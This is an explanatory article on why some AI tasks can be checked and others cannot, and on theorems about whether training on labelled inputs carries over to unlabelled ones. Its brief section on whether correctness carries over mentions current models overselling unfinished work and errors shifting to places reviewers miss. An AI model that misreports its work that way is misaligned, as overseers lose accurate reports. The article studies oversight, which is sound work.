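# How Tasks That People Can Check Differ from Tasks They Cannot, and Whether Training Carries Over

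## What makes a task checkable by people

Developers first train an AI language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer program can supply the scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how training software compares an answer with a known solution, or compiles code and runs tests on it, and so grades huge numbers of attempts that no person reads. Software can't grade creative writing, open-ended questions or long sequences of actions on a computer this way, because several different results may be acceptable and their quality may depend on taste or on consequences that arrive much later. For these tasks, developers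 rely on human judges or on models that imitate human judges.

People train a model on tasks that someone can score, then use it for a wider range of work, including work whose result nobody can judge on the day it arrives. Examples are a plan for a research programme, a new design for a large software system, and an opinion on whether another AI system is safe to release.

### Checker, time and tools

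A task is checkable for a given checker, with given time and tools, if that checker can judge its result with high reliability. Whether the same task is checkable may change with a different checker, more time or better tools. Reliability also comes in degrees, so there is no exact boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks.

Factoring a large number is one of the easier tasks to check. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to split RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, into two primes, both printed in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The search took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Checking the answer takes one multiplication, which a computer can do in a split second even for primes of 1,000 digits (*Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, 2024). A reader can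 do a weaker check with a pencil by multiplying the last three digits of each prime. The primes end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A wrong pair of primes would pass this pencil test about once in 400 times and would never pass the full multiplication.

People can check a factorisation without knowing how the solver found it. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition published a factor of the challenge number RSA-260 sixteen days before RSA-896 was factored, by the count in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Scientific American reported that Lu said little about the method beyond a remark about "good old paper and pencil". The factor was just as easy to confirm.

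The next example is a function with unit tests, which are small automatic checks that run the function on inputs for which the programmer already knows the right output. The tests run in seconds, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. A function that converts dates may pass fifty tests and still fail on 29 February if none of them includes a leap year.

A literature review takes more work to check, especially for missing papers. A checker can tell whether a paper belongs in the review by looking at that paper, but has to go through all the records again to see whether the review missed one. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), one reviewer took 1,176 minutes, almost twenty hours, to screen 1,131 records for a single review, and a team that split the job spent 1,628 minutes of combined time. Checking for omissions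 would take about that long again, and it still would not find papers that the original search never returned.

A research strategy, such as a laboratory's choice of which directions to fund for the next five years, is among the hardest tasks to check because nobody can run a test on it. The results take years to arrive and depend partly on luck, and the laboratory never learns how the directions it rejected would have turned out.

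### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Many proposals for supervising AI rest on the idea that evaluating a result is easier than producing it, as Leike (2024) noted in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives cases where the idea holds and cases where it fails. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, while a trial of its benefits would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and good test cases spare the checker from reading the code. Somebody has to produce the key or the tests beforehand, which is worth the effort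 when thousands of attempts will follow, as in training.

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from samples of ordinary professional work, reports that experts take an average of 109 minutes to review a model's output and 404 minutes to do the task themselves, so review takes about 27 percent as long. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) concludes that if an expert reviews every draft, even a model that worked instantly and never failed could make that expert at most 3.7 times as fast. The same paper notes that GDPval assumes perfect review. The 109 minutes measure how long graders took, not how often they were right. The ratio can be much lower with a different checker. *benchmarking real work*, a proposal for collecting test tasks from engineers' daily jobs, expects an engineer who has just finished a task to be able to grade a model's attempt in under 5 percent of the time the task took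 to make, though this is a target and not a measurement.

Catalini, Hui and Wu turned the same ingredients into a formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). Write *t* for the time until the truth about a result comes out, *E* for the checker's experience and *w*(*E*) for the price of that checker's time. The cost of checking is then

*c* = *w*(*E*) × *t* / *E*

and people check a task only if *c* stays below *B*, the most that anyone will pay for the check. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can foresee an outcome without waiting for it. It also raises the price of the expert, and if the price rises faster than the experience, the better checker is the dearer one. Multiplying by the whole waiting time may look odd when the expert spends only an afternoon on the task, but Catalini and colleagues count the period during which the expert remains answerable for an error that nobody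 has found yet. The formula is a modelling assumption with no data behind it. Its use is to keep apart two quantities that people tend to run together, because the cost of having a machine do the task follows a separate formula and falls as computing power grows. A task can therefore be almost free to do and still too expensive to check.

### Inputs with labels and inputs without

Suppose a software company trains a model on code changes. Each training example has a request (such as fixing a wrong date on the Paris office's invoices), a proposed change to the code, and the verdict of a senior reviewer who has an hour to judge it. Once the model does well on these, the company asks it to replace the database behind its entire payment system. A reviewer would need months to judge that change, because some faults appear only under rare loads and others only when engineers try to build on it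 the next year.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, provide terms for this situation. An input here is a request together with a proposed change, and its true label is whether the change is in fact good. The covered set, *S*, contains the inputs the reviewer judges, and the uncovered set, *T*, contains those left when the reviewer's hour runs out. The reviewer's verdict is a pseudolabel, an imperfect supervisor's substitute for the true label. If the reviewer approves a change with a hidden flaw, the pseudolabel is "good" and the true label is "bad". Coverage expansion means that a model trained only on *S* also performs well on *T*. In the example, a model trained on invoice fixes would also judge database replacements correctly.

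Any difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is a distribution shift. Shifts are often mild, as when the same kinds of request arrive in different proportions, and developers can then give the rarer kinds more weight in training. Reweighting doesn't work here because *S* and *T* have no inputs in common, and no weighting of invoice fixes will produce a database replacement. Coverage expansion has to come from some similarity between the two sets. Lang and colleagues prove that it does occur under a condition called expansion, which roughly means that every sizeable set of possible mistakes in *T* has many neighbours in *S*.

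The covered set *S* differs slightly from the set of checkable tasks. A reviewer under pressure may approve the new database after an hour, which gives the change a label and puts it in *S*, although nobody could have judged it reliably in that time. Training on real work involves both wrong labels, which teach the model something false, and missing labels, which leave it to rely on whatever it learned elsewhere.

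### Five differences

Developers tend to choose training tasks that are easy to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The most verifiable tasks are those where everyone agrees what a good solution is, a program can check solutions in seconds and in bulk, and scores track quality closely and distinguish better solutions from worse ones. *Benchmarking real work* points out that tasks that are hard to grade rarely get into benchmarks either. The tasks selected for training and testing tend to differ from the rest in length, novelty, time until feedback, domain and difficulty.

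The most visible difference between tasks people can check and tasks they can't is length. An hour is enough to review a ten-line code change but far too little for one that touches four hundred files, and Yang and colleagues observe that human evaluation becomes more expensive as a model's reasoning gets longer and it takes more actions. The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, is how long people take to complete tasks that an AI system finishes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. But some long tasks come with a way to check the result. An engineer who spends a year translating a large program into another programming language can run the old and new versions on a million inputs and compare the outputs.

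Novelty makes work harder to check because reviewers mostly recognise faults they have seen before. They can read a change that follows a familiar pattern in minutes, but if a change stores the company's records in a way nobody there has seen, they have no precedent to compare it with. Tools can remove this obstacle too. For example, a proof-checking program tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so it handles a new theorem exactly as it handles an old one.

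Feedback can take milliseconds, as with a compiler error, or years, as with a venture-capital investment, to use Catalini and colleagues' examples. A task that can't be checked now may be easy to check later. A forecast of next year's rainfall will be easy to score next year, but a developer whose training run ends next month can't score it in time.

The usual contrast by domain, between mathematics or code and writing or strategy, is a rough guide to which tasks people can check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports experiments with easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify training sets drawn from one collection of mathematical problems. For the easy set, a rule-based program could confirm the final answer. Open-ended solutions gave symbolic checkers too little to check, so the researchers used a language model to judge them.

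Difficult tasks are often hard to check, because a reviewer who could not have written a change may also fail to see what is wrong with it. Yang and colleagues note that on tasks near or beyond expert level, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors. Factoring is a well-known exception because it is very hard to do but trivial to check.

Being short, familiar and easy does not make a task checkable. Leike gives the example of judging which of two replies is less offensive, which may have no single crisp answer. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) uses the example of a page on company culture. Anyone can read the page in a minute, but no test will show whether it is good. Its effects may show up in the company's profits, but only long afterwards.

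The five differences can vary independently, so evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others. A model that trains on easy mathematics and then does well on hard mathematics has generalized to more difficult tasks, but the domain and the speed of feedback have not changed. The payment database and the invoice fix share a domain but differ in length, novelty, time until feedback and difficulty.

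### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, often sort tasks by how clear their standards are. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Leike's spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria. Success is verifiable, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. The paper's examples of fuzzy tasks include identifying the objects in a picture and working out what a research paper implies.

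People judge one of those two examples much better than the other. Almost anybody can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can write down a complete rule for it. Judgements about research are less reliable. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues therefore distinguish hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which people's own verdicts are "systematically flawed". Their examples from AI safety research are deciding what an experiment on a small model implies for a powerful one, combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions, and steering a body of research.

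Systematic errors are a bigger problem than independent ones because adding reviewers does not correct them. If each reviewer errs on a fifth of cases, independently of the others, a majority vote of three errs on about 10 percent of cases, and a vote of nine on about 2 percent. But if all the reviewers make the same mistake on the same cases, a vote of nine is wrong as often as a single reviewer, and a model that learns from their verdicts learns the mistake too.

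*Benchmarking real work* uses "fuzzy" for anything hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily tell whether the work met it. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a natural kind. A reader's comment on that essay singles out tasks that are hard to verify only because checking them takes a lot of money or time, and says AI will probably automate these much sooner than the others. That seems right, since people can check such tasks if they put in enough money and time. Those help less with the conceptual arguments that Carlsmith (2025) discusses in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which people can check only by thinking about them. For some tasks, nobody should run the decisive check. The most direct way to learn whether a method makes a very powerful AI system safe would be to deploy the system and watch,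 which Griffin, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares to testing a drug whose failure shows only when the patient dies.

### Whether correctness carries over

Training on tasks with checkable answers can improve a model on fuzzier ones. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems with an automatic checker raised its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, from 26.5 to 64.2. But judges can still score open-ended chat, so this result does not show that training carries over to tasks people cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that models' good writing is weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly, because people can judge writing and developers have trained on those judgements. Training against human approval may also push the remaining errors to places where reviewers miss them. Ryan Greenblatt,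 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, attributes the misbehaviour of current models, such as overselling unfinished work, mainly to the way training grades hard-to-check tasks.

Whether training carries over to uncheckable tasks is hard to test, because measuring a model on those tasks would require the labels that are missing. Leike describes two alternatives: experimenters can observe the real outcome, for instance by running the code, or pay a more expert person for better labels than the ones the model trained on. Both methods fail as tasks get harder, because there is eventually no better expert to hire and nobody wants to bring about some of the outcomes. Experimenters can then only imitate uncheckable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge and a layperson cannot, with the layperson as supervisor and the specialist's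 answer withheld, and research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ended.

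## Theory of how labels spread to unlabelled inputs

If enough links exist between the covered set *S* and the uncovered set *T*, a model's behaviour on *S* can sometimes be used to prove an upper limit on its errors on *T*. Lang and colleagues prove such a limit for classification, in which a model chooses among fixed answers such as "good" and "bad". They call the model in training the student and the source of its labels the teacher. The teacher may be a person, a weaker model or a one-line rule.

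In the running example, the student has to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule covers only about 6 percent of the reviews and makes mistakes, such as labelling a review positive because it says "Watching it was an incredible burden". So within each class, *S* contains both correctly and wrongly labelled reviews. The other 94 percent of the reviews are *T*, and the student never trains on them.

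### How a mistake on T shows up on S

The proof gives each input a neighbourhood, the set of inputs that count as close to it. The natural neighbours of a written review are its paraphrases. The theorem holds for any choice of neighbourhoods, as long as closeness is mutual. A student is robust at an input if it gives the same answer to that input and to all its neighbours.

Suppose an uncovered review reads "I loved every minute of it", and the student wrongly classes it as negative. Some paraphrase of the review contains the word "incredible" and therefore lies in *S* with the label "positive". If the student is robust at the original review, it also classes the paraphrase as negative, which conflicts with the label. A mistake that nobody could have noticed on *T* thus causes a conflict on *S* that anyone can count.

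This would be little help if a thousand mistakes on *T* all led to the same labelled review, which the expansion condition rules out. Two sets of inputs, *A* and *B*, satisfy (*c*, *q*)-expansion, with *c* between 0 and 1, if every subset that makes up a share *p* of *B* larger than *q* has neighbours that make up more than a share *cp* of *A*. With *c* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.01, mistakes that fill 20 percent of *T* must have neighbours that fill more than 18 percent of the correctly labelled part of *S*. The theorem requires expansion only for subsets larger than *q* that could be the robust mistakes, or the robust right answers, of some student that the training could produce.

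Wrong labels also provide evidence. If the student is robust at a review in *T* and right about it, it is also right about the neighbours in *S* that the rule mislabelled, so it disagrees with their labels. Under these conditions, a student that is robust and mostly right on *T* must disagree with some of its training labels.

### The bound on uncovered inputs

Theorem 4.2 of Lang and colleagues turns this reasoning into a formula. It treats one class at a time, for instance the reviews that really are positive, and uses these quantities, with shorter symbols here than in the original:

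- α is the share of labels in *S* that are wrong, which must be below one half.
- *d* is the share of *S* on which the student's answer differs from the label.
- *r* is the share of *T* at which the student is not robust.
- *c* and *q* are the expansion values. Expansion must hold from *T* to the correctly labelled part of *S* and also from *T* to the wrongly labelled part.

If *d* + *r* < *c*(1 − *q* − α), then

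error rate on *T* ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) × *r* + max(*q*, (*d* − *c*α) / (*c*(1 − 2α)))

The first term covers the inputs at which the student is not robust. The argument does not apply to these, so each one counts as a mistake, plus a small extra amount because it also weakens the evidence from wrong labels. In the second term, *c*α is the disagreement that even a perfect student would show, so only disagreement beyond it is evidence of mistakes. The term takes a maximum with *q* because a set of mistakes smaller than *q* may have too few neighbours to be detected. The condition in front excludes a student that is wrong on almost all of *T*, which would otherwise be hard to distinguish from one that is right on almost all of it.

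Suppose that 10 percent of the labels are wrong (α = 0.10), the student disagrees with 12 percent of the labels (*d* = 0.12), the student is not robust on 2 percent of *T* (*r* = 0.02), and *q* = 0.01. The bound then depends on *c* as follows.

| *c* | *d* + *r* | *c*(1 − *q* − α) | Upper limit on the error rate on *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.801 | 0.064 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.534 | 0.148 |
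| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.267 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.134 | none, because the condition fails |

Counting reviews shows where the 0.064 comes from. Suppose the class has 1,000 reviews in *S*, 900 of them correctly labelled, and 1,000 in *T*. Suppose also that the student is not robust on 20 of the reviews in *T* and makes robust mistakes on another 200. With *c* = 0.9, the neighbours of those 200 would include at least 18 percent of the 900 correctly labelled reviews, which is 162, and the student would disagree with the label on each of them. The other 780 reviews in *T*, which the student gets right robustly, would have neighbours among at least 70 of the 100 mislabelled reviews, and it would disagree with those labels too. That makes at least 232 disagreements, but the student has only 120, so it can't have made 200 robust mistakes. The most it can have made is 44. Adding the 20 reviews on which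 it is not robust gives 64 in 1,000, or 0.064.

With *c* = 0.3, each mistake on *T* accounts for far fewer disagreements on *S*, so the same 120 disagreements allow an error rate of up to 40 percent. Once *c* falls below about 0.25, the limit is above 50 percent, the error rate of random guessing between two answers.

Much of the bound's strength comes from assuming expansion to the wrongly labelled inputs as well. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that assumes expansion only to the correctly labelled part of *S*. It limits the error rate to *r* + max(*q*, *d*/(*c*(1 − α))), which is about 0.17 in the example with *c* = 0.9, compared with 0.064 under the first bound.

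Earlier work of this kind assumed complete robustness for most inputs, meaning that the network's answer stays the same on all of an input's neighbours. This is a strong assumption, since a review doesn't qualify if the answer changes on even one strange paraphrase. Lang and colleagues instead allow the answer to change on a small share of an input's neighbours. If a student's answers to a review and a random paraphrase of it differ 1 percent of the time on average, then at most 10 percent of reviews can have answers that change on more than a tenth of their paraphrases. This weaker assumption requires a stronger expansion condition, which must still hold after a small share of the links between neighbours is removed.

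### Why the student's representation matters

A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. It can reproduce the two-word rule exactly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word zero. This student does perfectly on the training objective but has learned nothing about reviews without those words. When Lang and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier, it classed every uncovered review as negative, so it got all the negative reviews in *T* right and all the positive ones wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50.1 percent.

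They then trained a second student on the same labels. This student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It reached 81.8 percent accuracy overall, against 89.4 percent for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. On *T* it correctly classified 85.8 percent of the negative reviews and 74.9 percent of the positive ones.

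Both students had the same labels and the same uncovered set, so *S* and *T* alone do not determine whether training carries over. The bag-of-words student fails the theorem's requirements because it is not robust: paraphrasing a positive review to include "incredible" flips its answer. SentenceBERT embeddings represent the meaning of the whole text, so it is hard for a linear classifier to react to one word and ignore the rest. The student using them could not copy the rule exactly and learned something closer to sentiment.

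### The measurements on film reviews

To test whether real data meet the expansion condition, Lang and colleagues used the IMDb collection of 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. The rule was right on 89.5 percent of the negative reviews it covered but only 67.1 percent of the positive ones. They trained five students, each on a different random 80 percent of the covered reviews, and used the rule's labels to decide when to stop training. Many studies use true labels for that step, which makes the results look better.

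Measuring *c* is hard because two reviews in a collection are almost never paraphrases of each other, so the researchers generated the neighbours. For each covered review, a paraphrasing model that could not output the two trigger words wrote a version that fell in *T*. For each student, the researchers found the share of correctly labelled reviews whose paraphrase landed among the uncovered reviews the student got wrong, and divided that share by the mistakes' share of *T*. They computed the same ratio for wrongly labelled reviews whose paraphrase landed among the student's right answers. They used the lowest ratio among the five students as their estimate of *c*.

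| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in *S* (α) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement with labels (*d*), worst of five students | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Expansion from *T* to correctly labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion from *T* to wrongly labelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Upper limit on the error rate on *T* | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Actual error rate on *T*, worst of five students | 0.16 | 0.29 |

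The limits come from a version of the theorem that lets the two kinds of expansion differ. Both limits are lower than the error from guessing, and the actual errors are lower still. The limit is close to the actual error for positive reviews but more than twice the actual error for negative ones. Even the worst student made fewer errors on unlabelled positive reviews than the rule made on labelled ones.

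The figures for negative reviews are less reliable than they look, because the researchers left out the term for non-robust inputs when they computed the limits. With an expansion of only 0.16, the theorem's condition holds only if the student is non-robust on less than roughly 2 percent of *T*. By the inequality in the proof, each percentage point of non-robust reviews would also add about four points to the limit. The estimate of *c* could be too high, because some student other than the five might have a worse set of mistakes, or too low, because the method finds only one neighbour for each covered review and so understates how far any given set expands.

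A companion theorem covers pseudolabel correction, in which a student makes fewer errors than its teacher on the labelled inputs. For negative reviews, the theorem's upper limit on the student's error was 0.05, below the rule's error of 0.11, and the actual error was 0.04. For positive reviews, the limit was 0.37, above the rule's 0.33, and the student did worse than the rule, at 0.35. The limit was therefore below the rule's error only where the student improved on the rule, though this is only two cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) later used the same kind of limit for a model that outlines cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. The limit was 0.32 and the actual error was 0.17. The paper calls this reasonably close, but a limit nearly twice the actual error would not help much in deciding whether to trust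 the model.

### What it takes to estimate expansion

Lang and colleagues also prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion. The value measured on a sample exceeds the true value by at most an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*V*/*n*), where *n* is the sample size and *V* is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of mistakes the family of students can produce. A sample is enough because only the mistakes of possible students have to expand. Checking all subsets exactly is computationally intractable, and even finding the worst set for a given family of students is hard, so the researchers used five trained students instead.

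The constants in the formal version are large. The rule mislabels only a few hundred positive reviews in the whole collection, and for a sample that small the permitted error is greater than 1, which exceeds any possible value of *c*. So the theorem shows that the quantity can in principle be measured, but it does not guarantee that the IMDb figures are accurate.

A bigger obstacle for uncheckable tasks is that nearly every step of the estimate uses true answers. The researchers need them to sort *S* into correctly and incorrectly labelled inputs, to assign the inputs in *T* to their classes and to find the students' mistakes on them. In the IMDb test, they also used a classifier trained on true labels to discard paraphrases whose sentiment had changed. They could do this because the film review collection includes the answers.

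A developer whose model judges replacements of payment databases can measure much less. The developer can measure *d* by comparing the model's verdicts with the labels on invoice fixes, and can measure how often the verdicts change between neighbouring inputs in both *S* and *T*, because that requires no labels. A more expert reviewer with more time could estimate α on a sample of the invoice fixes. But measuring *c* requires a sample of database replacements with their true verdicts, and if the developer had many of those, the task would be checkable. Lang and colleagues meant their procedure as evidence that the assumptions can hold in real data, not as a tool for such cases.

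### Earlier results under stronger assumptions

The idea of using one source of information to label training data for another goes back to *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998). A learner can recognise a web page either by the words on the page or by the words in hyperlinks that point to it. Blum and Mitchell train one learner on each of these views and use each learner's predictions on unlabelled pages as extra training examples for the other.

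Blum and Mitchell's setting is the best case of the film-review theorem. Suppose the labels depend only on the link words and the student reads only the page words. Count two pages as neighbours if they have the same page words. The student gives neighbours the same label, so it is perfectly robust and *r* = 0. Assume also, as they did, that among pages of the same class the link words carry no information about the page words. Then any group of page texts that the student gets wrong is equally common among labelled and unlabelled pages, so *c* = 1 and *q* = 0. The bound reduces to (*d* − α)/(1 − 2α), which is 0.025 in the worked example.

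The independence assumption is very strong. In code review, it would mean that among changes that are actually good, whether a reviewer managed to judge a change does not depend on its contents. That is hardly plausible when reviewers skip long and unfamiliar changes. The next section covers how such skipping affects *c* and *q*.

In self-training, a model learns from labels that an earlier model predicted. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that this can remove errors instead of copying them. Their version of expansion compares a set with its own neighbourhood inside the same class, so their *c* is greater than 1. They require that the teacher is wrong on less than a third of every class, that *c* is above 3, and that few inputs have neighbours from another class. Write μ for the share of inputs that do.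 A student that fits the teacher's labels while giving consistent answers to neighbours then has an error rate of at most

2/(*c* − 1) × (teacher's error rate) + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ

With *c* = 6, μ = 0.001 and a teacher that errs on 10 percent of each class, the limit on the student's error is about 4.2 percent. At *c* = 3 the first factor would equal 1 and the student would have no guaranteed advantage over the teacher, which explains the threshold.

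This result does not transfer well to missing labels. An unlabelled input can only be treated as one of the teacher's mistakes, so at least two thirds of each class would need labels, and the two-word rule labels only 6 percent of the film reviews. An older bound from the literature on rule-based labelling does even worse, since it counts every unlabelled input as an error and would put the error rate there at 94 percent or more.

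Wei and colleagues clarify that expansion, in all these theorems, is a property of all possible inputs rather than of the ones in a data set. In high dimensions, any two training examples are far apart and have no neighbours in common. They illustrated this with a network that generates images. For images that a classifier got wrong, they searched the network's possible outputs and found similar images that the classifier got right. The most similar images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. A method that spreads labels only among collected examples would therefore fail where a neural network, which gives an answer for every possible input, might succeed.

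*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) applies Wei and colleagues' expansion condition to a change in the inputs. In subpopulation shift, the classes stay the same but the kinds of example within them change, as when a vehicle classifier trained on cars and vans is then given buses. The method starts with a teacher trained on the original kinds, spreads its labels to the new ones, and produces a student better than the teacher. This is closer to the question of checkable and uncheckable tasks than ordinary self-training is, but the student must be very robust in the strict sense, and it trains on unlabelled examples of the new kinds. In Lang and colleagues' setting, the student trains only on the covered inputs, so its robustness on *T* must come from elsewhere, mainly pretraining.

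### Overlap density

Later work asks which data make the expansion large. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, assume that inputs can contain two kinds of pattern. A weak teacher can use the easy pattern, while only the strong student can learn the hard one. Some inputs have just one of the two, and others have both. The share with both is the overlap density. (The word refers to patterns that occur together in one input, and not to a resemblance between the inputs in training and the inputs in use.)

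In the software company example, some code changes fail an obvious test and also contain a subtle timing fault. The reviewer rejects them because of the failed test, without noticing the timing fault. A stronger model trained on these verdicts can learn that the timing fault goes with rejection, and can then recognise it in changes that pass every test. If no change had both problems, the reviewer's labels would contain no useful information about timing faults.

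Shin and colleagues adapt the expansion argument to derive a bound for inputs with only the hard pattern. Suppose the teacher mislabels 400 of 1,000 such inputs, the student robustly agrees with the teacher on 90 percent of the correctly labelled overlap inputs, and expansion from these to the mislabelled hard inputs is 0.8. Then the student is right on at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the 400 mislabelled inputs, or 288. If the student disagrees with the teacher on 300 of the 1,000 hard inputs, at most 12 of those disagreements are new errors. The student therefore makes at most 124 errors, 112 on inputs the teacher mislabelled and 12 new ones, compared with the teacher's 400.

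They tested the idea with language models on 19 data sets, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. Since the data sets don't mark which inputs contain both the easy and the hard pattern (overlap inputs), an algorithm had to guess. It treated inputs on which the weak model was unsure as containing only the hard pattern (hard-only inputs), then picked the remaining inputs most similar to those as overlap inputs. The student generally improved as the share of detected overlap inputs in the training data rose. With too few, it did worse than its teacher. With a moderate number, it did about as well or slightly better, and with many it came close to a student trained on true labels. They confirmed in a simulation with known patterns that most of the gain came on hard-only inputs.

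The result suggests collecting more of the inputs that connect what checkers can judge with what they can't. In one experiment, an algorithm that repeatedly sampled from whichever of two sources seemed to contain more of these inputs produced better student models than random sampling did, at least on the two data sets the paper features. Shin and colleagues describe their two-pattern model as a simple version of what is probably a more complex mechanism. In their main theorem, the hard inputs also have labels, though bad ones, so the theorem covers correcting labels, not inputs that nobody labelled.

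### What pretraining contributes

The SentenceBERT student succeeded because of what its representation already contained. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this advantage mathematically. In its model, the right answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space, which the student must learn. A randomly chosen starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, with a typical correlation of about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. When the target has no simple overall trend and the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, a student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from true labels.

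Yao and colleagues model pretraining as finding the strongest direction of variation in unlabelled data. If that direction is close enough to the target direction, the student starts in a region where each training step pulls it towards the target more strongly than the teacher's bias pulls it away. Its error then falls to a floor that depends on training noise and the square of the teacher's bias. The proof guarantees only that this region extends at least 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the target, depending on the function that turns the direction into an answer, but in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

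They also followed two real language models through pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each version learned from a weaker model's judgements of which replies were more helpful or more harmless. The earliest versions didn't beat their teachers. Later ones did, and then their accuracy levelled off. How well a linear classifier could read helpfulness or harmlessness from a version's activations predicted its success better than its pretraining loss did, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. Some of that correlation is expected, because the weakly trained students were also linear classifiers on the same activations. The experiment shows that pretraining helps a student to overcome bad labels. It doesn't test inputs unlike those the teacher labelled, because the test data came from the same collections as the training data.

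*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a less optimistic theory. It proves, in its own framework, that simply training a strong model on weak labels does not yield a consistent estimator, meaning one whose error vanishes as the data grow. The original model and the weak labels have different biases, and mixing the two generally does not cancel both. This result is compatible with the expansion theorems, which guarantee at most a limited error rate, and with the floor in Yao and colleagues' result, because a student can be much better than its teacher and still converge on wrong answers to some questions.

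### What such a theorem can and cannot show

An expansion theorem shows that labels on one set of inputs can guarantee something about another, even if the labels are few and some are wrong. The student may still do well when *c* is small or the condition fails, as it did on negative reviews, where the limit was 0.37 and the actual error was 0.16. The theorems also assume that every input has one fixed true label, so they don't cover fuzzy questions on which well-informed experts disagree.

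Whether the guarantee extends to uncheckable tasks depends mostly on which inputs count as neighbours. Almost any film review is one paraphrase away from the labelled set, because adding a single word is enough for the rule to label it. The rule also did not skip reviews for being hard to judge. By contrast, no rewording turns the replacement of a payment database into an invoice fix that a reviewer can assess in an hour. Counting any two code changes with the same underlying flaw as neighbours would raise *c*. But a robust student would then be one that already gives the same verdict on a flaw in a small change and in a huge one, and it is uncertain whether training produces such a student. Experiments on weak supervision under distribution shift, described in a later section, test this directly.

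The bound is also an average over a fixed distribution of inputs, and developers may use the student in ways that change that distribution. For example, a company might use a student with a proven error rate of at most 6.4 percent on *T* to score a second model's outputs, and train the second model towards high scores. The second model will produce more of whatever the student overrates, so its outputs will no longer be a typical sample of *T*. Errors that are rare in *T* may be common among these outputs, and the theorem would not limit the error rate on them until the company had values of *c* and *r* for the new distribution.

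## Theory of selection when only checkable tasks get labels

Code reviewers skip long and unfamiliar changes, whereas the two-word rule did not skip film reviews for being hard to judge. The reviewers' choices produce a selection effect, a bias that arises when whether an input gets a label depends on properties of the input or its answer. The usual statistical remedy is to give rarely labelled cases more weight.

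### Weights for rare labels

The remedy rests on an assumption called covariate shift. The mix of inputs may differ between training and use, but any given input must have the same right answer in both. Write *Q* for the distribution of inputs in training and *P* for the distribution in use. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on transfer learning, derive the identity behind the method:

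average loss under *P* = average under *Q* of *w*(*x*) × loss, where *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

The ratio *w*(*x*) is the importance weight. An input that is ten times as common in use as in training counts ten times.

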